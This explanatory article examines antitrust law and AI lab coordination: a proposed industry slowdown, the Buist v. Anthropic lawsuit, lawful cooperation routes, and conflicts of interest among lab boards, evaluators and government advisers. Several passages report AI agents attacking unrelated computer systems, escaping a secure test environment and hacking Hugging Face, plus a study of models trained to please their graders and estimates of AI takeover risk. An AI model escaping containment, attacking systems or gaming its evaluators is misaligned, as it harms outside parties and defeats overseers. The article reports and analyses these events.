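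The employees did better in their own lawsuit. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low, and in 2015 she approved one for $415 million, or about $6,400 before legal fees for each of more than 64,000 workers. The workers' expert had estimated their losses at about $3 billion, which a jury verdict would have tripled. Even with unusually frank emails as evidence, the companies paid less than a seventh of the estimated losses.

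### When does similar behavior become an agreement?

The employees sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", as Lawfare quotes it. The agreement can be as informal as a handshake, but there must be one, and competitors often behave alike without agreeing to.

Suppose one lab raises its subscription price by $5 and another does the same a week later. The second lab may simply have seen that customers had nowhere cheaper to go. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is legal even if each lab expected the other to follow. It is illegal if the two labs first assured each other that they would both raise prices. Customers pay the same in either case, so a court has to look for evidence that the labs exchanged assurances.

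Direct evidence of an agreement, such as Otellini's email about a handshake, is rare. Without it, judges look for "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. These include behavior that would make no sense for a company acting alone, a motive to conspire, and unusual communication between the companies. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy.

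Courts give little weight to the fact that executives know one another or attend the same meetings. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed a case against guitar makers whose executives had met at trade association events, because such meetings have ordinary purposes. That year the federal appeals court in Chicago also ruled for four phone companies that had raised the price of text messages while their executives were meeting through a trade group. One executive had called the increases "collusive" in an email, but the court found no proof that the companies had agreed to raise prices.

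The content and timing of a conversation matter much more than how close the participants are. In 1974 a Maryland real estate broker hosted a dinner for competitors and announced that his firm was raising its commission from 6% to 7%. The guests discussed the increase, and several of their firms raised their rates in the following months. A federal appeals court upheld criminal convictions in 1979. The broker had not asked for any promises, but the jury could infer an agreement from what the guests said and did next.

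A friendship between two lab leaders shows, at most, that they had an opportunity to agree. A message from one to the other about a release date, followed by a delay at both labs, would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

### The 2026 proposal to slow down together

Support for a slowdown grew over the summer of 2026. In a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said in late July that he had discussed the need to slow down.

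*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, proposes three steps. First, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and he urged other labs to do the same. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said this was urgent because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

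Amodei knew that the second step raised an antitrust problem. He wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought the government did not have to take part in the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

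Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start "the work of providing this confidence". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

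Altman and Amodei may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation. Labs can share tests or adopt the same safety standard with little legal risk, but agreeing on how fast each may improve its models directly limits competition. Altman also welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, so his refusal to wait may have applied only to sharing tests and adopting common standards.

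### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They seek triple damages, an order to stop the alleged conduct, and a jury trial.

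Conspiracy cases usually depend on secret meetings. The plaintiffs in *Buist* cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and instead argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei proposed it in his essay, the other leaders accepted it in their replies, and Lehane confirmed it. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

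Companies can face collusion cases over what they say in public. The appeals court that covers California held in 1990 that oil companies' public price announcements could help prove an agreement. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest how the company and its only rival could end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted, because a different law lets it act against an invitation to collude. Private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* cannot use that law and must prove an agreement.

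The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving an agreement to slow down from the public statements alone. The leaders named no speed, start date or penalty, and supporting a proposal differs from promising to carry it out. Almost three months later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was still asking in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* what pacing meant and which concrete steps it required (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes joint work and not just shared opinions. But if that work was about testing or security, the statement would not show an agreement to slow down.

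The plaintiffs also have to show harm. They sued six days after the essay appeared, so subscribers had little time to lose anything. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs need to show only a threat of harm to get a court order against future coordination, so that part of their case may be stronger.

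Later slowdowns could help either side. OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own training delay in November. The plaintiffs could argue that both companies were carrying out the agreement. The companies could reply that each had its own reasons, and the escape was a good reason for OpenAI to pause. The plaintiffs accept that each lab may slow down on its own.

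The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when the case began. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling, dismissal or settlement.

Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives labs a reason to be less open. If a judge accepts a request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, the next executive with doubts about a safety agreement may decide not to request one publicly. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for an exemption, but they are using Amodei's discussion of one against his company.

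### Would a court accept safety as a reason?

Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. Lawfare warns that a detailed pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because direct competitors would be deciding together when to bring products to market.

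Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those terms would make a slowdown agreement harder to break, but they would also make it easier to prove that the rivals had agreed. They also resemble the rules that price-fixing groups use to catch members who cheat.

The rule of reason would not necessarily protect labs that agreed not to race. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Labs that defended their agreement by saying that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

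Labs can better defend cooperation if it improves the product. Customers may want a model that does not attack other people's computers, and shared testing could make such models available sooner. This argument supports joint work on safety tools more than it supports an agreement to keep a safe, finished model off the market.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is why a lab would prefer a joint slowdown to a separate one, and why an antitrust lawyer would worry. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, but if all the labs slow down together, more of the burden falls on their customers.

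### Lawful ways to work together

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about waivers suggests. He points to several existing avenues under US law, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. These avenues protect research much better than they protect an agreement on the speed of AI development.

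| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the government for rules together | Companies are generally immune when they lobby jointly, even for rules that reduce competition | The limits must come from the government |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department says in advance whether it intends to sue over a plan | Customers can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and ventures that notify the government face single, not triple, damages | It generally does not cover limits on members' separate research |
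| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies get a defense against antitrust claims | The president must find a threat to national defense, and officials must supervise |
| New exemption from Congress | It could protect an agreement on speed from private lawsuits | It needs votes that the labs may not have |

The second row shows a weakness in the idea of a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot cancel a subscriber's right to sue, so their waiver would not have prevented *Buist* unless Congress had also passed a law.

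Agency guidance could still help a great deal with ordinary safety research, because it would reassure cautious lawyers who may otherwise advise against legal joint work. A separate article in Lawfare proposes that the two agencies restore and update their guidance on working with competitors, and state that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In 2014 they similarly told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law.

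Congress looks unlikely to exempt the labs from antitrust law soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together under an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Huamani reported that President Donald Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the executives at the White House meeting (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press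 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord carries little antitrust risk because companies can audit themselves without competing less. But it would not protect a side agreement to slow down. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support gasoline prices, but the court held that informal approval did not make the plan legal.

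Amodei now favors legal limits on the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes required risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and broader pacing of the most advanced models. A law would bind even a lab whose leader distrusts the others, and elected officials would decide how much progress to give up. But it would take longer than an agreement among a few executives, and labs in other countries might ignore it.

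### How much would trust help?

Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, with the following annual profits in billions of dollars (A's first).

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Labs A and B would each earn more if both slowed down than if both raced. But A earns more by racing whatever B does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if B slows down, and 5 instead of 2 if B races. Trust does not solve this problem, because A earns more by racing even when it is certain that B will slow down. The labs would need something else, such as an inspector, a penalty or the prospect of retaliation next year.

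Trust matters if the leaders also care about safety. Suppose A's leaders think a reckless race is dangerous enough that racing ahead alone is worth only 6 to them, not 10, and leave the other numbers as they are. They now prefer to slow down if B will, and to race if B won't. If p is the chance that B slows down, A should slow down when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 6p + 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.6. A phone call from an old colleague could change A's decision by raising p from 50% to 70%.

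Cooperation is harder with five labs. If one racing lab is enough to ruin the plan, A needs all four others to slow down. Even if A thinks each has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only about 41%. At 90% each, it is about 66%, which is just enough. A friendship between two leaders therefore does little to help if they both distrust a third.

These numbers are invented, and they cover only the companies' payoffs. The first table could also describe two companies deciding whether to keep prices high, so the payoffs can't show whether an agreement is good for the public. That depends on whether the danger is real and whether the agreement reduces it.

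Events in 2026 suggest that shared fear can partly substitute for friendship in bringing rivals together. Musk and Altman supported Amodei's proposal on the same day, despite Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman's public quarrel with Amodei. But their statements were easy to make, and there is no public evidence that any of them has slowed down because another promised to.

There is better evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety tests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each gave the other special access, and each found faults. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice. The labs could test each other's models without being friendly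 or agreeing on the speed of development.

### Safety cooperation that hid collusion

Companies have also used joint technical work to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had presented their joint research as cooperation for the public's benefit. They denied the charge and settled without admitting it, but agreed to stop restricting one another's work.

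Engineers from German carmakers met regularly to discuss technical questions, including the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Companies may lawfully discuss such things, but in 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had also agreed not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million and spared Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement.

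The carmakers' experience suggests that labs that agree on a safety standard may also come to agree, perhaps without saying so, that none of them will exceed it. A published minimum that each lab is free to exceed is much safer than a private understanding about what is reasonable. Outside evaluators could check each lab separately, so the labs would not need to show each other their plans.

### What fierce competition does and does not rule out

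The labs compete so hard for staff that a general agreement not to recruit from each other looks very unlikely. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were, but did not deny that Meta was recruiting from OpenAI. One company that refuses to join an agreement, as Facebook did in 2008, can make it expensive for the others to keep to it. In 2010 Google gave its employees a 10% raise while Facebook was hiring many of them.

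The labs also appear to compete for customers and capital. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumor about Anthropic, and later asked its investors not to fund certain rivals. Neither action would make much sense if the labs had a broad agreement to limit competition with one another.

However, companies can compete fiercely in one area while colluding in another. Google launched Android in 2008, in direct competition with Apple's iPhone, while the two companies still had a secret agreement not to recruit each other's employees. Poaching among the AI labs is therefore weak evidence against an understanding between any of them on prices, release dates or suppliers. There is no public evidence of any such secret understanding.

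Competition for staff may also help spread safety practices. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if engineers can change employers, so an agreement between labs not to recruit each other's staff would weaken it, even if they described the agreement as a way to protect secrets or calm the race.

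## Do the ties reach the people who are meant to check the labs?

Rival labs' safety promises mean little unless someone can check that each lab keeps them. Governing bodies inside the labs, outside evaluators who test the models, or government officials and their advisers could do this. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has ties to all three groups. He founded the nonprofit that later spun off the evaluator METR, and he helped oversee Anthropic until he joined the US government's AI testing agency in 2024, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

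### Who chooses and pays Anthropic's trustees?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and can elect four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic.

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Shah was once a managing director of GiveWell, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, co-founded GiveWell, but that is a distant tie. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

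Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but get hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, a person familiar with the matter told The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). A trustee who wants to keep that income depends on the other trustees for another term, which is safer than depending on management.

A job offer could be a greater temptation. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But he went straight from supervising the company to working for its management, so if the trust has a waiting period, it was very short or somebody waived it. Outsiders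 can't check, because the trust's governing agreement is secret.

### How founders and staff can limit the trust

The trust elects four of the board's directors, and the founders' special share lets them choose the other three. The trust's majority is less secure than it looks because the founders also have some influence over one of its four seats. If the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the company's employees vote on the matter, 凤凰网 reported, citing a TechCrunch article.

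Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is using the exemption for controlled companies, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

The trust might want a board that would delay a profitable but dangerous model. It can fill three seats without anyone's approval, and the founders can fill three. If the committee objects to the trust's fourth choice, the employees decide. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), they vote through a class of stock that the founders do not receive. The founders and employees could therefore block the trust's fourth director, although they apparently could not fill the seat themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that together they can overrule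 the trust.

OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to quit, and Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on a much narrower question. A good argument for the vote is that five part-time trustees may misunderstand the company, and employees are more likely to notice if they do. But many employees own shares and would lose money from a long delay, so their vote is not a disinterested check on the trust.

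The trust has also been slow to use its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post about the company's charter, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. The trust had chosen three of the sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. The trust could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat.

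The founders' influence will fade if they leave or disagree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their special share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. When most of the founders have left and the special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, making it harder for a new shareholder to take control quickly. The trust will then have the most power at the company.

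The trust's powers beyond choosing directors are less clear. A Wall Street Journal article, published in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions. But according to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing says trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both could be true if the trust's veto covers only rare events, such as a change to its own powers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board over releasing a dangerous model.

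### The OpenAI Foundation supervises a board much like its own

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It holds a special share that lets it appoint the company's directors and gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece by Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, complain that the company's charter does not define those decisions. The Foundation would keep both powers even if it sold its 26% stake.

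No founders' share or staff vote limits the Foundation, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. In October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman, and all except Zico Kolter were also on the company's board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, which checked the list against OpenAI's announcement. Two more people have since joined both boards, and Christiano has joined only the Foundation's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company.

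| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it can choose | Four of seven | All |
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing directors, including Altman |
| Its financial interest in the lab | None | About 26% of the shares |
| Main limit on its independence | Founders and staff can contest one of its four choices | Nearly the same people sit on both boards |
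| Power to stop a model's release | None that Anthropic has made public | Its safety committee can halt a release |

A director who sits on both boards already knows the company's business, but may approve a product launch for the company and then review its safety for the Foundation. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with this much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a charitable reason to want the company to grow. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, which the Foundation could spend on good causes.

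The main protection against this conflict is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, with advice from an internal group. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem and be willing to overrule him.

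Christiano's public comments suggest that a director with old ties to a lab can still criticize the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year. Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These comments do not show whether the committee would vote to stop the work.

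Independent overseers can also do harm. A Harvard Law School paper described by Fortune (2026) argues that the directors who fired Altman in 2023 hurt investors and damaged the mission they were protecting, because he returned and the directors most worried about safety left. That is a better reason to choose overseers who understand the company and prepare carefully than to give its managers more influence over who oversees them.

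### Outside evaluators depend on the labs for access

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, both founded to study risks from advanced AI, test what models can do and whether they might deceive or disobey people. Their reports could give Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors a source of information besides management. But no US law gives evaluators a general right to enter a lab, so they negotiate access with the companies they examine.

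Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than the removals, because a warning is much less useful if it appears after millions of people have started using the model.

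A lab chooses its evaluators and may choose different ones next time, whereas a bank cannot replace government examiners whose findings it dislikes. An evaluator that wants to keep its access to the lab therefore has a reason to be polite, even if the lab never threatens it.

METR also has personal ties to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project at Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Christiano now helps supervise OpenAI, which METR evaluates. This tie is fairly weak, because METR became a separate organization years before Christiano's appointment. METR has said it relies on donations and takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

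Apollo's early funders included Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI. Apollo also does joint research with the labs. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of how training can teach a model to please whoever grades it. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 model, so outsiders could not have done it without OpenAI's help. But an evaluator that hopes for another joint project has more to lose from an argument with the lab.

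METR's published work gives some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Financial News reported that in August 2026 METR released the first independent findings on how OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would act against people's wishes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

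In the review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check the examples themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment even if they doubt its independence.

METR now has confidential access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, much like a law firm with two rival clients. It could help one lab by describing a mistake it saw at the other, but that might break a promise of confidentiality. Agreements that let evaluators share urgent safety information without commercial details would reduce this problem.

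### Investors and former lab employees in public roles

In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, named Marc Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, whose 13 members advise Pentagon leaders on military strategy and modernization. Andreessen's venture firm has made large investments in defense technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*). He is also a Meta director, and his firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. When he was appointed, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. There is no public evidence that he has advised on that dispute.

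Andreessen's appointment is legal, but his financial disclosure is not public. Part-time federal advisers often file confidential reports, which government ethics officials can read. A criminal statute generally bars advisers from working on specific matters that would affect their own finances, such as a contract for a company they partly own, but it has less effect on broad advice about strategy. Andreessen would probably have to stay out of a decision about one supplier, but he could argue for more spending on new technology in general, which could benefit companies in his firm's portfolio.

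The government can also waive the conflict rule. David Sacks, a venture investor who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received two waivers that year, one for each subject. An appointing official may grant this kind of waiver after finding that the adviser's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Both waivers are public and list investments that Sacks had sold or promised to sell.

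The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates he sold the others. A spokeswoman for Sacks said that he had followed the rules, that the claims of a conflict were false, and that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investments to sell. The number of investments does not show how much he could gain, since many may be tiny. But without their values, readers cannot check the official finding that his interests were too small to matter.

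People also move from government to the labs. Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, became an adviser to OpenAI in November 2026. Dean Ball, who helped write President Donald Trump's AI plan, had joined OpenAI in July. Anthropic's trust appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff, to the company's board in February. In September, Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of a British government research agency and joined Anthropic.

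Officials who expect to work for a lab may go easier on it while still in government. They may instead be stricter, to show a future employer that they are good at their jobs. US law generally stops former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, but it lets them advise a company behind the scenes.

The United Nations has tried to limit such ties on its scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence for governments but cannot regulate anyone. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from a list recommended by the secretary-general. They serve as individuals for three years and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest to the UN, though this does not by itself let the public judge those conflicts. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, which stops any one lab from filling the panel with its staff.

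### Can disclosure and recusal make up for the ties?

People usually defend these appointments, like shared directors and lawyers, by saying that experts are scarce. US law accepts a version of this argument, letting officials allow a member of a federal advisory committee to take part despite a conflict of interest if the need for that person's services outweighs the danger. Confidential disclosure can also help with recruitment, because some qualified people would refuse to publish their family's finances. An ethics official still reads the confidential disclosure and decides when the adviser must step aside.

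The shortage of qualified candidates is a good explanation for Christiano's appointment, since few people have comparable experience in both alignment research and government testing. It does not explain every choice, because Anthropic also found a central banker, an astrophysicist and a foreign policy specialist for its trust, none with an apparent history at a lab. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, its members have fewer ties to the industry but depend more on Anthropic's managers and on METR to tell them what the technology can do.

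The need for experts also does not justify all of the secrecy. Publishing the trust's agreement would show whether former trustees must wait before taking a job at Anthropic, without revealing anything about a trustee's private life. The Pentagon could list the companies on which Andreessen may not advise and still keep the size of his holdings private. Evaluators could report how many passages a lab removed and whether they objected to the removals.

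Recusal also works only if enough people remain. Suppose a panel has five experts, each with ties to a different lab. When it reviews one of those labs, one expert withdraws and the other four can still decide. If all five have ties to the same lab, nobody is left to review it, even if they all disclosed their ties honestly.
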